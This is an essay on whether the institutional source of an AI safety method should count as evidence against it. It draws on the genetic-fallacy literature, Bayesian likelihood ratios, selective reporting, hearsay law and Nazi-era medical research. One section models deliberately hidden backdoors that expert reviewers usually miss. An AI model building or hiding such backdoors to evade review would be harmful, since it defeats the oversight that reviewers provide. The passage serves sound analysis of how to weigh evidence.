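# Whether a method's institutional origin should count against it in AI safety

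## The question and the debate over the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim or method solely by where it came from. ("Genetic" here refers to origin, not genes.) The charge is easy to make in AI safety because many of the field's methods come from institutions that some people distrust, such as armed forces, intelligence agencies, and the companies that build and sell AI systems. People who distrust an institution tend to distrust its methods too, and their opponents tend to reply that this is a fallacy. The strength of that reply depends on what the critic of the method is claiming.

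Suppose researchers at a company that sells access to a chatbot publish a safety filter for it. The filter is a second, smaller model that reads each answer before the customer sees it and blocks any that would help someone make a poison. Their paper reports that in the company's own tests the filter stopped nearly every dangerous answer and rarely blocked a harmless one. A critic says the paper is worthless because the company earns more if customers and regulators think the chatbot is safe. A defender says the critic has committed the genetic fallacy and should read the paper.

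The defender and the critic are partly answering different questions. The defender is asking whether the filter is valid, meaning whether it does what the researchers claim under the conditions they state. (In logic, a deductively valid argument is instead one whose premises, if true, guarantee its conclusion.) Validity depends on the filter and the answers it reads, so the name on the paper doesn't change it. The critic is asking how confident an outsider should be that the filter is valid. An outsider who can't rerun the tests has to rely on what the company reports, so it matters a good deal who the company is and what it would have published if the tests had gone badly.

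Acceptance is the decision to use, standardise or rely on the method. A hospital might be convinced that the filter works but turn it down because it doesn't want to depend on one supplier or give that company money. Another might adopt the filter despite serious doubts because the alternative is no filter at all. Neither decision is much evidence of whether the filter works. In *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, Epstein (2010) makes a related point about criticism that draws on the history of an idea, arguing that theorists have wrongly assumed that a claim can deserve criticism only for being false. The first hospital can object to the company's conduct without making a mistake about evidence, but it would make one if it inferred from "we shouldn't buy this" that "this doesn't work".

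A filter, like a drill, is also neither true nor false. Strictly speaking, then, when the issue is truth, nobody can commit the genetic fallacy against the filter itself, only against a claim about it. There are usually several such claims: that the filter catches dangerous answers, that it lets harmless ones through, that it will keep working once users try to get around it, and that no cheaper method does as well. The company's interest may bear on these claims quite differently. An outsider with access to the chatbot could test the claim about dangerous answers in an afternoon, while the claim about cheaper methods depends on which alternatives the company tried.

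### Where the term came from

Philosophers usually credit the term "genetic fallacy" to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who used it in their 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. Mortimer Adler had already made the complaint in 1926, when he reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* in *The Nation* and accused Durant of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", by which he meant replacing logic with psychology.

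Cohen and Nagel described two mistakes, as Srinivasan recounts in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*. The first is assuming that whatever is logically simplest must also have come earliest in time, as in armchair histories of how "primitive" people invented language or signed a social contract. The second is supposing that the history of a science, an art or an institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure. Neither is much like the dispute over the filter, because neither has to involve a suspicious source. Even a respectful history of geometry would be an example of the second mistake if its writer offered it as a substitute for the proofs.

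The term's meaning then broadened, and textbooks never quite agreed on its limits. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, collects the rival definitions. Some authors treat the fallacy as a kind of *ad hominem*, an attack on the speaker. Others count any verdict on a belief, favourable or unfavourable, that rests on the belief's history. Still others count only attempts to reject a belief that way. Klement notes that Morris Engel's textbook defines the fallacy as condemning an idea for its source, then explains the error by saying that origins are irrelevant to an idea's viability. If that explanation is right, praising an idea for its source is just as bad. It seems better to define the fallacy to include both, because "This comes from the most safety-minded company in the business, so it must be sound" makes the same mistake as rejecting a method for its source.

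Most definitions share the idea that the source is standing in for something else. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) quotes the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, who describes judging an assertion by its source "rather than by the evidence or argument available for it". His wording presupposes that evidence is available and that the person judging can get at it.

### Discovery and justification

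The textbook warnings rest on a distinction that Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He separated the context of discovery, which covers how someone came to think of an idea, from the context of justification, which covers the reasons for accepting it. Those reasons are laid out in a logical order that may look nothing like the order in which they occurred to anyone. Reichenbach assigned the study of discovery to psychologists, sociologists and historians, and the study of justification to philosophers. Wesley Salmon defined the genetic fallacy as treating a fact about discovery as though it were a fact about justification.

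The standard illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream gives no reason to believe or doubt that benzene is a ring, because chemists have since gathered plenty of experimental evidence for the ring, and none of it depends on what Kekulé dreamt.

Reichenbach seems to have had a political reason for drawing the distinction as well. He wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin in 1933, while the Nazis were condemning scientific theories for their "Jewish origin". Ward and Srinivasan both report the philosopher of science Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction was partly a response to this, since if it holds, whether a physicist is a Jew has no bearing on whether the physics is any good. Srinivasan adds that if Reichenbach was right, this history is irrelevant to the merits of his distinction.

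So the distinction between discovery and justification helps guard against people who would reject good work because of who did it. But it doesn't answer the critic of the filter. Kekulé's dream supplied only an idea, and the evidence came from elsewhere, whereas the company supplied both the idea and the evidence for the filter. If the critic had objected that someone in the sales department first thought of the filter, "that's only discovery" would be a sufficient reply. But the critic is objecting to who ran the tests, which are the justification for the filter.

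Defenders of the distinction can accept this. Ward gives Larry Wright's example of a driver who believes the car needs servicing because it makes a clunking sound. The sound caused the belief and is also a good reason for it. The defenders deny that being a cause automatically makes something a reason. Someone has to show separately that clunking cars tend to be faulty, or that products tested by their own makers tend to work.

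### Three views of the fallacy

On the textbook view, a belief's origin is irrelevant to its truth. Klement, who teaches the fallacy to his students, gives a simple example. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat and false if it isn't, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from looking or from a blow to the head. Likewise, if a politician adopts a position on gun control only because a study found that voters would otherwise remove her, it doesn't follow that the position is mistaken. Nor would it follow that the position is correct if she had adopted it at a cost to her campaign funds. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), an entry in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, qualifies this view slightly, stating that origin may be informative but need not determine whether a claim is true.

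All of that is right about truth, but it is less help to someone who doesn't yet know the truth and is looking for signs of it. Here Klement himself and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree with the textbooks and hold that origin is sometimes relevant. Yudkowsky (2008) begins *The Genetic Fallacy* by saying that he finds the idea of the fallacy strange. People trust a move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends because they know how its program searches through possible games, even though they can't check the search themselves. Their confidence rests entirely on how the recommendation came about, and there seems nothing wrong with that.

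Yudkowsky explains the fallacy by distinguishing the original cause of a belief from its present support, the sum of everything now known for and against it. For benzene, the present support is so strong that it screens off the dream, meaning that someone who has the experimental evidence learns nothing further from hearing about the dream. It would make no difference now if the idea had come from a fraudulent medium. Where no such clear-cut evidence exists, people should pay attention to sources, giving experts more credence than laymen and distrusting those with untrustworthy motives who can offer no argument apart from their own authority. Yudkowsky adopts the commenter Hal Finney's suggestion to call this sound use of origins "the genetic heuristic". The fallacy is then the narrower error of presenting the origin as if it settled the issue when other justifications are available.

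He also gives advice that counts against the critic of the filter. He says to be suspicious of accusations about origin when they target beliefs you already dislike. He warns against expecting to learn much about a technical question from the motives of the people involved, because technical arguments, where they exist, take priority. But when a source you relied on turns out to be bad, he recommends going back over everything you got from it, and being worried if all of it still looks right.

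Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, goes further and blames the concept of the genetic fallacy itself. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), he grants that a belief's origin is irrelevant when someone has independent proof. Someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number can forget that they learnt it while drunk or from a Nazi. The origin of the Nazi research on smoking, his opening example, is likewise irrelevant now that there is later evidence. But most beliefs don't come with anything like a proof. People at a séance with a Ouija board, a board of letters over which a cup seems to move by itself, may conclude that they are hearing from the dead. Psychologists have found that the participants unknowingly push the cup with tiny muscle movements. Nobody would call it a fallacy to doubt that the dead were speaking after learning this.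 Likewise, if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone and then turns out to suffer from clinical delusions of persecution, it is still logically possible that the CIA is listening, but no sensible person would take that possibility seriously.

Boudry concludes that the concept of the genetic fallacy rests on a distinction between the reasons for a belief and its causes that nobody can draw in a principled way. He blames logic teachers' old habit of faulting arguments for not being deductively valid, when hardly any everyday argument is.

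Boudry concedes that it would be a fallacy to claim that an origin *proves* a belief false, a point that a reader pressed against him in a comment on his essay. When the definition of the fallacy includes "solely" and "as if that settled it", it covers only reasoning that Boudry also rejects. And none of the writers here thinks that the dream still bears on the structure of benzene. They disagree about how often good evidence is available. The textbook examples suggest that it usually is, and that people talk about origins to avoid looking at it. Boudry thinks that such evidence is rare. His view better fits a safety method that has been tested only inside the company that sells it, at least until somebody outside repeats the tests.

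### Klement's argument schemes

Klement does something the other two don't, which is to write out the forms that a sound argument from origin can take. He writes S for a person and p for what the person believes. Four of his schemes form two matching pairs:

1. S's belief that p results from a chain of causes that includes the very state of affairs that makes p true. Therefore p is true.
2. S's belief that p results from a highly reliable process, one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. Therefore p is true.
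3. S's belief that p results from a chain of causes that includes a state of affairs that makes p false. Therefore p is false.
4. S's belief that p results from a highly anti-reliable process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Therefore p is false.

Scheme 1 is deductively valid but close to circular, since a person could hardly know that the cat's being on the mat caused the belief without already knowing where the cat is. Scheme 2 makes its conclusion likely but not certain, and people use it constantly. For example, she was standing six feet away in daylight, so she's probably right about the cat. A fifth scheme loosens the first. If something else, q, caused the belief, and p is likely given q, then p is likely. A good engineer's belief fits this scheme. Genuine test results caused her to believe that the filter works, and given those results it probably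 does.

Outsiders usually have to guess what caused a belief. Schemes 6 and 7 are versions of the first two in which the cause is inferred as the best explanation of the belief. Klement's example is his belief that the 2004 Olympics would take place in Athens. He can't remember where he got it, but he knows he doesn't form such beliefs by shaking a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. He concludes that he probably read it somewhere dependable, and that it is therefore probably true. He calls this self-referential abduction, an argument that starts only from the fact that somebody believes p and concludes p.

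A lot of trust in AI companies rests on this kind of argument. Their researchers are clever and seem to believe in the filter, and the best explanation is that they have seen it work. Scheme 8 is the reply that defeats such an argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. Perhaps the researchers would have believed in the filter anyway, because their jobs depend on it. Klement's point is that this reply can look exactly like a textbook genetic fallacy and still be sound, since the other side brought up the origin of the belief first. The reply defeats only the argument, though, and doesn't show that the filter fails.

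Klement therefore sees an asymmetry: schemes 3 and 4 are as good in form as 1 and 2, but people can seldom use them because their premises are seldom true. An unreliable process normally turns out to be haphazard, like a magic eight-ball, which is right about half the time. Discovering that a belief came from such a process leaves it without support but gives no evidence that it is false. For that, the process would have to be anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than right. Anti-reliable processes are hard to find. Klement's examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and a hidden set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it.

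Another of Klement's examples shows that anti-reliability needs to be defined with some care. He suggests that an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about someone's life is anti-reliable. Those predictions will mostly be false, but so are most detailed predictions, whoever makes them. The astrologer's saying that you will marry a dentist in March doesn't make that any less likely. A source counts as evidence against a claim when it is more inclined to make the claim if the claim is false than if it is true. On yes-or-no questions where the two answers are about equally likely beforehand, this is the same as being wrong more often than right. On other questions, one can be true without the other.

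### Sources with an interest in the answer

Most of the institutions that people distrust in AI safety have something to gain from one particular answer, unlike an eight-ball, which answers at random. It isn't obvious at first which side of Klement's line these institutions fall on.

If a company would announce success whatever its tests showed, its announcement shouldn't change anyone's view of whether the filter works. The company is then unreliable in Klement's sense, and the critic can conclude that the paper is no evidence either way, but not that the filter doesn't work. For the paper to count against the filter, the company would have to be more likely to praise its filters when they fail than when they work. Some sources might be like that, such as a burglar who recommends locks he knows how to open, but a company that simply wants to sell filters has a reason to praise good and bad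 ones alike. Most companies are probably more reliable than one that would always announce success, because praising a filter that plainly fails is risky if customers can find out. The paper's existence is therefore some evidence in the filter's favour, though less than it would be from somebody with nothing to sell.

The company's interest also biases its claims in a particular direction, unlike an eight-ball's randomness. If the company reports that its filter *fails* against some kind of request, the report costs it money, so an outsider has more reason to believe it than to believe the praise. "Don't trust the company about its own product" is therefore too crude even as a rule of thumb.

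So the asymmetry survives, but it protects the company less than it might seem to. Suppose an outsider was confident in the filter only because of the paper, then learned that the company would have published the same paper whether or not the filter worked. The outsider should return to whatever confidence was reasonable without the paper, which could be quite low if filters of this kind usually disappoint. This also seems the best way to read Boudry's examples. Learning about the unconscious muscle movements removes the only evidence for ghosts, which were never very likely, but it isn't evidence against them. The same applies to the friend's delusions and the story about the CIA.

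Lack of support is often reason enough not to accept a claim. Someone deciding whether to rely on a filter meant to stop poisonings can say no because they have no good reason to think it works, even without proof that it fails. In such a case, a critic who shows only that the source is unreliable may have shown everything the decision requires.

Critics can suspect bias without assuming that anybody is lying, so a researcher's sincerity doesn't answer them. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* describes a billionaire who, after real study, sincerely believes that taxing income is theft and has sophisticated arguments for it. The belief still fits his interests so neatly that it is fair to suspect they helped produce it. Worsnip distinguishes two ways this can happen: wishful thinking, where wanting something to be true helps produce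 the belief, and motivated reasoning, where wanting to *believe* it does. The second is usually indirect, because people can't believe things just by deciding to. A researcher who hopes that the filter works might look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one, and honestly report what is left.

### Irrelevant influences

Worsnip is mainly asking whether the billionaire himself should be less sure of his belief about taxation once he notices how well it suits him. Philosophers have argued over such questions under the heading of irrelevant influences. Their stock case comes from G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen of the 1934 textbook), who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while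 Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defines such an influence as a factor that has affected a belief without bearing on its truth. These influences are everywhere, and if they were all grounds for doubt, nobody could believe anything. Ronald Dworkin dismissed the problem. He argued that either you have good reasons for your belief or you don't, and if you do, you can count it as luck that your upbringing led you to them. Vavova replies that this would let people shrug off even the discovery that they had been brainwashed. She proposes that learning about an influence matters only when it is evidence of error. Roger White, whose 2010 paper she discusses, argues that the influence has no sceptical force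 of its own, and that any such force comes from other things, such as the discovery that intelligent people disagree.

The two views differ less than they seem to when applied to the filter. On Vavova's account, the company's funding of the tests would be worrying if it was a sign that something had gone wrong in them, and on White's account it would be worrying because of some further fact, perhaps that outside testers got different results. Either way, the critic has to explain what effect the funding had. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, makes the stronger claim that learning where a belief came from can by itself make it less justified. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses what he calls gray cases, where learning a belief's origin causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He argues that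 the discovery can still be a practical reason to do something. For a safety filter, the obvious step would be to have someone else run the tests.

Srinivasan doubts we can infer that a believer lacks knowledge just because the belief's origin had nothing to do with its truth, and her reason applies directly to institutions. A critic might tell her that she holds her feminist beliefs only because of left-wing indoctrination, an unreliable way of forming beliefs. She would answer that she instead formed them by reflecting on women's experiences, including her own. There seems to be no neutral way to decide which description is correct, because anyone choosing between them will rely on what they already think of the beliefs.

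The same thing happens with the filter. "A company with a chatbot to sell" and "a team that fixed its test questions in advance and published every result" could both be true descriptions of where the paper came from, but they suggest very different degrees of reliability. This is easier to resolve than in ethics, because an outsider can check some of the details that matter: whether the team fixed its questions in advance, whether it published everything, and whether anyone without a stake has tried the filter.

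## How the source of a method can count as evidence

An outsider who learns how the company chose its test questions still has to decide how much that should change their confidence in the filter. Bayes' rule lets them calculate this by multiplication.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 40% chance of being true therefore has odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Going the other way, odds of 2 to 3 mean 2 chances in 5, which is 40% again. In terms of odds, the rule is:

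odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a medical test, where the ratio for a positive result is the share of sick patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do. Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If a company would praise its filter whether or not it worked, its praise has a ratio of exactly 1. Only praise from a source that is anti-reliable in Klement's sense has a ratio below 1.

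The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who disagree about how likely a claim was to begin with can still agree about the ratio, because they can often observe how frequently a test gives each result. An admirer and a critic of the company might start from very different odds and both accept that passing a certain test should multiply those odds by nine.

But the ratio has to be calculated for the evidence the reader has. Someone reading the company's paper has seen a published pass, not the test itself. The chance of the company publishing a pass when the filter doesn't work depends on the company as well as on the test.

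### Screening off

There is a good argument that none of this should matter to a careful reader. In Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and gives it a 90% chance of being true. He gives 10% to an equally surprising claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes. Two other people then make claims about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, and Arthur gives it 90%. Ernie's explanation relies on several leaps of faith, though he says it is the best he could give anyone, and Arthur gives it 10%.

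A speaker's standing adds almost no evidence once we know the argument, but the argument still matters once we know the speaker's standing. Suppose Barry and Charles now write out full technical cases that are equally good, and Arthur checks the references. Barry's greater authority then gives him a small advantage at most. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David keeps nearly all the advantage his better argument gave him.

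Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night shouldn't change this, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler:

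night → sprinkler → slippery pavement

P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

The bar in the second line means "given". Knowing about the sprinkler screens off the night, as the experiments on benzene screen off Kekulé's dream. Expert opinion works the same way if true claims tend to have good arguments in their favour and experts believe things because of those arguments:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

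Someone who knows the middle term gains nothing from the last one.

Yudkowsky himself says that authority always keeps a little weight in practice. A better expert is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and hearing a lesser expert's arguments can't make up for the ones that expert missed. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuition that comes only from thirty years' experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, although he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

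A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin made a more damaging objection to the essay. He argued that people give a full case to an audience able to follow it in only a few technical fields, and that even when they seem to, they often present a small fraction of what persuaded them. The diagram's middle term is everything that convinced the expert, but the reader gets only what the expert wrote down. Yudkowsky agreed that this was "surely true". He replied that people nevertheless tend to defer too much where they could partly evaluate the arguments, that experts follow the herd and overlook mathematical errors, and that it is generally wiser to rely more on argument wherever possible. He added that it would be a mistake to believe a non-expert's plausible talk rather than mathematics one can't follow.

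That seems reasonable as advice, but a partial check doesn't screen off the source, because it can easily miss a single mistake that ruins the argument. Another commenter made this point in 2024, adding that popular cranks do well because their audiences wrongly think they know enough to judge. An outsider reading a paper about a safety filter is often in this position, able to follow the paper but not to tell what is missing.

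The diagram also leaves out the possibility that the source chose what the reader would see. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Fear of persuasion*, a podcast episode, the economist Robin Hanson gives this as a reason why people are wary of arguments from someone with an agenda: they will hear a persuasive case without hearing the counterarguments that a different speaker might have included. What the reader sees then has two causes:

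merits of the method → published evidence ← interests of the source

Yudkowsky's essay has an example with this structure too, although he doesn't apply it to authority. If you roll two dice, you learn nothing about the second from seeing the first. But if you know that they add up to 7 and you see a 6 on the first, the second must be a 1. Similarly, you learn nothing about whether a company's filter works from its publishing habits until you have seen the company's evidence. After that you can learn quite a lot from them, because a company that publishes only its successes might well have had one to publish even if the filter didn't work.

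A writer at Econlib (2008) who often disagrees with better-informed people likes to ask them what he would conclude if he had read everything they have. He thinks he would most likely hold a more sophisticated version of his present view. That answer is rather convenient for him, but it is still a good idea to ask a company what we would conclude if we had seen every test it ran.

### One pass chosen from ten tests

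Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a safety method has a 40% chance of working. A working method passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a useless one passes it 10% of the time. The source runs the test once, the method passes, and the source publishes the result, as it would have published a failure. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9, so the odds that the method works rise from 2:3 to 6:1, and the probability rises from 40% to about 86%.

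Now suppose the source ran ten independent versions of the test and published one pass without mentioning the other nine results. A working method is almost certain to pass at least one of the ten. A useless method fails all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so it passes at least one about 65% of the time. The likelihood ratio is now only about 1.5 (1/0.65), and the method's chance of working is about 51%.

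Nobody has lied here. The method did pass the published test, and a reader who checked the analysis line by line would find nothing wrong. The problem is the nine missing results. If the reader learnt that all nine were failures, they should conclude that the method almost certainly doesn't work, since one pass and nine failures are about 43 million times more likely from a useless method than from a working one. If all nine were passes, the method would be almost certain to work. The 51% averages over every possible mix of passes and failures.

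A published pass is weaker evidence when the source chose which of its ten tests to publish after seeing the results. If the source had committed in advance to publishing the third test whatever the result, a pass would justify the full 86%, even if the source ran nine others and never published them.

Readers usually don't know whether a source has done this, so it helps to know who the source is. The table shows the effect of increasing suspicion that the source ran ten tests and reported only one that passed.

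| Chance that the source picked a pass from ten tests | Chance of a published pass if the method works | Chance of a published pass if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the method works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 86% |
| 10% | 91% | 15.5% | 5.9 | 80% |
| 50% | 95% | 37.6% | 2.5 | 63% |
| 100% | nearly 100% | 65.1% | 1.5 | 51% |

Two readers of the same paper could therefore reasonably end up at 80% and 63% because they have different opinions of the company, and neither would be committing the genetic fallacy. Even the most suspicious reader in the table ends up above the original 40%.

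The ten versions could all come from one experiment. The medical statistician Jonathan Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, describes ways to get many results from a single study: measure the outcome several times or on several scales, analyse the measurements by different methods, or split the participants into subgroups. (Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical evidence.) The filter's developers could likewise try several rules for deciding which answers count as dangerous. Results from the same data aren't independent, so ten of them would give a useless method fewer chances to look good by luck than ten separate tests would, but a reader who sees only the best one still can't take it at face value.

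The source can fix this by publicly registering its protocol before the test, stating what it will test, how it will score the answers, and which result it will report. If it then publishes that result whatever it is, the likelihood ratio goes back to 9 and the figure to 86%. This holds for any source, including a chatbot company, an army or the method's fiercest opponent. Readers no longer need to judge whether the source chose its results honestly, because it decided what to report before it saw them.

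Registration works only if it covers every test, because a source could otherwise run nine in private and register the tenth once it knew the answer. Registration also doesn't make a test harder. If useless methods pass the registered test 60% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a method is useful from 40% to only 50%, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than the pass picked from ten. But at least a reader can see from the protocol that the questions are easy and calculate the likelihood ratio accordingly.

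### A flaw that somebody hid

A source that publishes everything may still have hidden something in the method. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a design has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and outside experts review it and find nothing. Assume that such reviews catch 80% of accidental flaws and never raise a false alarm. A sound design then always gets a clean review, while a flawed one gets it 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a flaw is 0.2. The odds of a flaw fall from 1:19 to 1:95, and its probability drops to about 1%.

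Now suppose that any flaw in the design is a backdoor, a weakness the designer placed on purpose so that anyone who knows of it can defeat or steer the system. The designer is an expert who knows how reviewers work, and the same review catches only 10% of such flaws. A flawed design now gets a clean review 90% of the time, so the ratio is 0.9, and a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw only from 5% to about 4.5%.

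In this example, the designer's identity still mattered even though the reviewers could see the whole design. This suggests that publishing a method in full isn't enough to make its source irrelevant as evidence. Readers must also be able to understand the method, and even capable readers don't recognise a good backdoor.

More reviews of the same sort don't help much. After ten clean reviews, each with an independent 10% chance of catching the backdoor, there would still be about a 1.8% chance that it was there, which is higher than the chance of an accidental flaw after a single clean review. Even that estimate is optimistic, because if one team of experts misses a backdoor, the next will probably miss it for the same reason. It would be better to find a kind of review that catches more deliberate flaws, or a design in which they can't be hidden. If a proof showed that the design had no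 flaw of a certain kind, it would no longer matter, for that kind of flaw, who designed it.

A clean review of a distrusted source's design can still be worth something. The 5% was an assumption, and a critic has to justify it, for example with evidence that the designer had the skill to hide a flaw and something to gain from it. If the chance of a backdoor was one in a thousand before the review, it is slightly lower afterward, and accidental flaws remain the bigger worry. Ciphers from the US National Security Agency are a more serious case because the agency has the skill to hide a flaw and a reason to read other people's messages.

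### Statements against interest

The likelihood ratio also measures how much extra belief a company's bad news about its own product can deserve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the filter fails on requests in some uncommon language. The company would admit a real failure 30% of the time, but would report one by mistake only 1% of the time, since it has every reason to check before publishing something so damaging. An admission therefore has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of failure from 20% to about 88%. Silence would be much weaker evidence the other way, lowering the probability only to about 15%, because a company like this usually keeps quiet about real failures too.

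American courts use the same idea. Judges normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. There is an exception for statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person wouldn't have made them without believing them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) concerned how far this exception goes. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rental car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris confessed to transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson. He refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the judge let a federal agent repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted.

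The U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that themselves damage the speaker. Confessing to something doesn't make everything else in the confession more credible, and mixing in some damaging truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Harris had first told the agent a story about an unnamed Cuban and a delivery to a dumpster, then admitted that it was false. He gave up his only possible defence when he admitted that he knew about the cocaine, but he risked little by naming Williamson, which might have earned him a shorter sentence.

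If a company admits that its filter fails in one language but says it works well in all the others, only the admission deserves extra belief. Readers could easily miss this, because candour about one weakness makes the whole paper sound honest. The admission might be good evidence that the authors are generally honest, but a company that knew this could disclose a small weakness just to seem honest.

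Even the damaging part may have hurt the speaker less than it seems. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of the nine justices, would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so a denial was unlikely to work, and his best option was to admit his part while making it look small. A company is in much the same position if it reports a failure that a journalist is about to publish. An admission can also serve an interest that the listener hasn't thought of. The statement "Our model is so capable that it frightens us" sounds like a confession, but it might also attract investors.

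O'Connor noted that the reverse can also happen. "Sam and I went to Joe's house" sounds harmless until one knows that it links the speaker to a conspiracy. One needs to know something about the speaker's situation to tell which statements are damaging. Even a damaging statement shows at most that the speaker believes it, and a company that sincerely reports a failure may have misread its own tests.

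### Counting the same fault twice

Readers who distrust a source can overcorrect by discounting its evidence twice for the same flaw. Suppose a company publishes the one test it ran on the earlier method, which had a 40% chance of working, and the method passed. A reader finds the questions rather easy and estimates that useless methods would pass 30% of the time instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 instead of 9, and the method's chance of working is about 67%. The reader then notices that the company paid for the test and, knowing that companies often set themselves easy questions, divides the ratio by three again. That lowers the ratio to 1 and returns the chance to 40%, where it was before the test.

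A reader who trusts a result less because its questions were easy, and less again because of who funded it, is double counting, since the funding affected the result through the questions. Once the reader has examined the questions, the funding is no further evidence of how easy they were. Deducting for the funding would have been right before that, as a guess about the questions. Afterwards, the reader should replace the guess with what they found, and if the questions turned out to be hard, they should take the deduction back.

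Medical reviewers have had this argument about Cochrane's tool for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials. The tool rates each trial on several possible sources of bias, and some researchers wanted to add the trial's funding to the list. Sterne opposed this because he saw little evidence that industry trials use worse methods or involve more fraud than others. He argued that the main problems are selective reporting, unpublished studies, and the choice of what to compare a drug with. Giving every published trial a bad rating does not correct for the missing ones. In the case of the flu drug Tamiflu, he thought the bias lay in the meta-analysis, the calculation that pools the trials, because it almost certainly omitted the negative ones. He thought it made little sense to call the published trials themselves biased.

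The other side can reasonably answer that the list of flaws may be incomplete. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* includes a comment by Roseman that industry involvement can influence results in ways that the tool's existing items don't fully capture. If so, the funding is still evidence of bias after every item has been checked, and some further deduction is fair. Researchers have measured funding effects in drug trials, so this is more than a theoretical possibility. But the further deduction should cover only what the other items missed, and it is hard to see how anyone could quantify that for a single trial.

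Sterne suggested displaying conflicts of interest in every review and treating them as a reason to search harder for unreported results and look more carefully at the comparisons. *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool that takes a similar approach. Its questions help reviewers decide whether a trial's funders or researchers give grounds for "notable concern", and whether there is enough information to tell. Reviewers can then compare the trials that raise concern with the rest, or repeat the calculation using only the rest to see whether the answer changes.

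Someone assessing the safety filter could analyze the evidence with and without the company's own tests. If the two answers agree, the dispute about the company matters much less. If they differ, the company's influence is one possible explanation, but the outside testers may also have used harder questions or a different version of the chatbot. Those possibilities are worth checking before blaming the funding.

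## Medical research from Nazi Germany

German researchers working under the Nazis linked smoking to lung cancer. Other German doctors put prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp into ice water, killing many of them, to find out how to treat airmen rescued from the sea. The character of the regime does not settle how reliable this research was, because later studies confirmed the smoking link, while there is good reason to doubt much of the Dachau data. Some people would refuse to use the Dachau data even if it were sound.

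### Smoking and lung cancer

*The anti-tobacco campaign of the Nazis* (Proctor, 1996) reports that Germany had the world's strongest anti-smoking movement and most refined tobacco research in the 1930s and early 1940s. The authorities banned smoking in some public spaces, banned advertising, and restricted women's tobacco rations. Nazi medical and military leaders were concerned about health, but they also feared that tobacco would damage the race.

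Franz Hermann Müller studied lung cancer for his dissertation at Cologne in 1939. Hothorn and Everitt, in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge via Bayesian Inference*, credit him with the first modern controlled study of smoking and lung cancer, one that compared patients with people who didn't have the disease. Schairer and Schöniger published a similar comparison in 1943. They found that lung cancer patients were more likely to be moderate, heavy or very heavy smokers, according to the technical evaluation *Lung cancer and tobacco consumption* (2013).

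Studies of this kind, called case-control studies, compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. They can go wrong if patients remember their smoking differently from healthy people, or if the researcher picks an unusual comparison group. A researcher eager to please an anti-tobacco government could have picked healthy people who hardly smoked, so a foreign reader in 1943 would have been right to be a little cautious. But the government's interests were more mixed than its propaganda suggests. Proctor's *On playing the Nazi card* points out that tobacco taxes brought the Nazi state a great deal of money, including more than half the income of its storm troopers, and that soldiers received cigarettes throughout the war.

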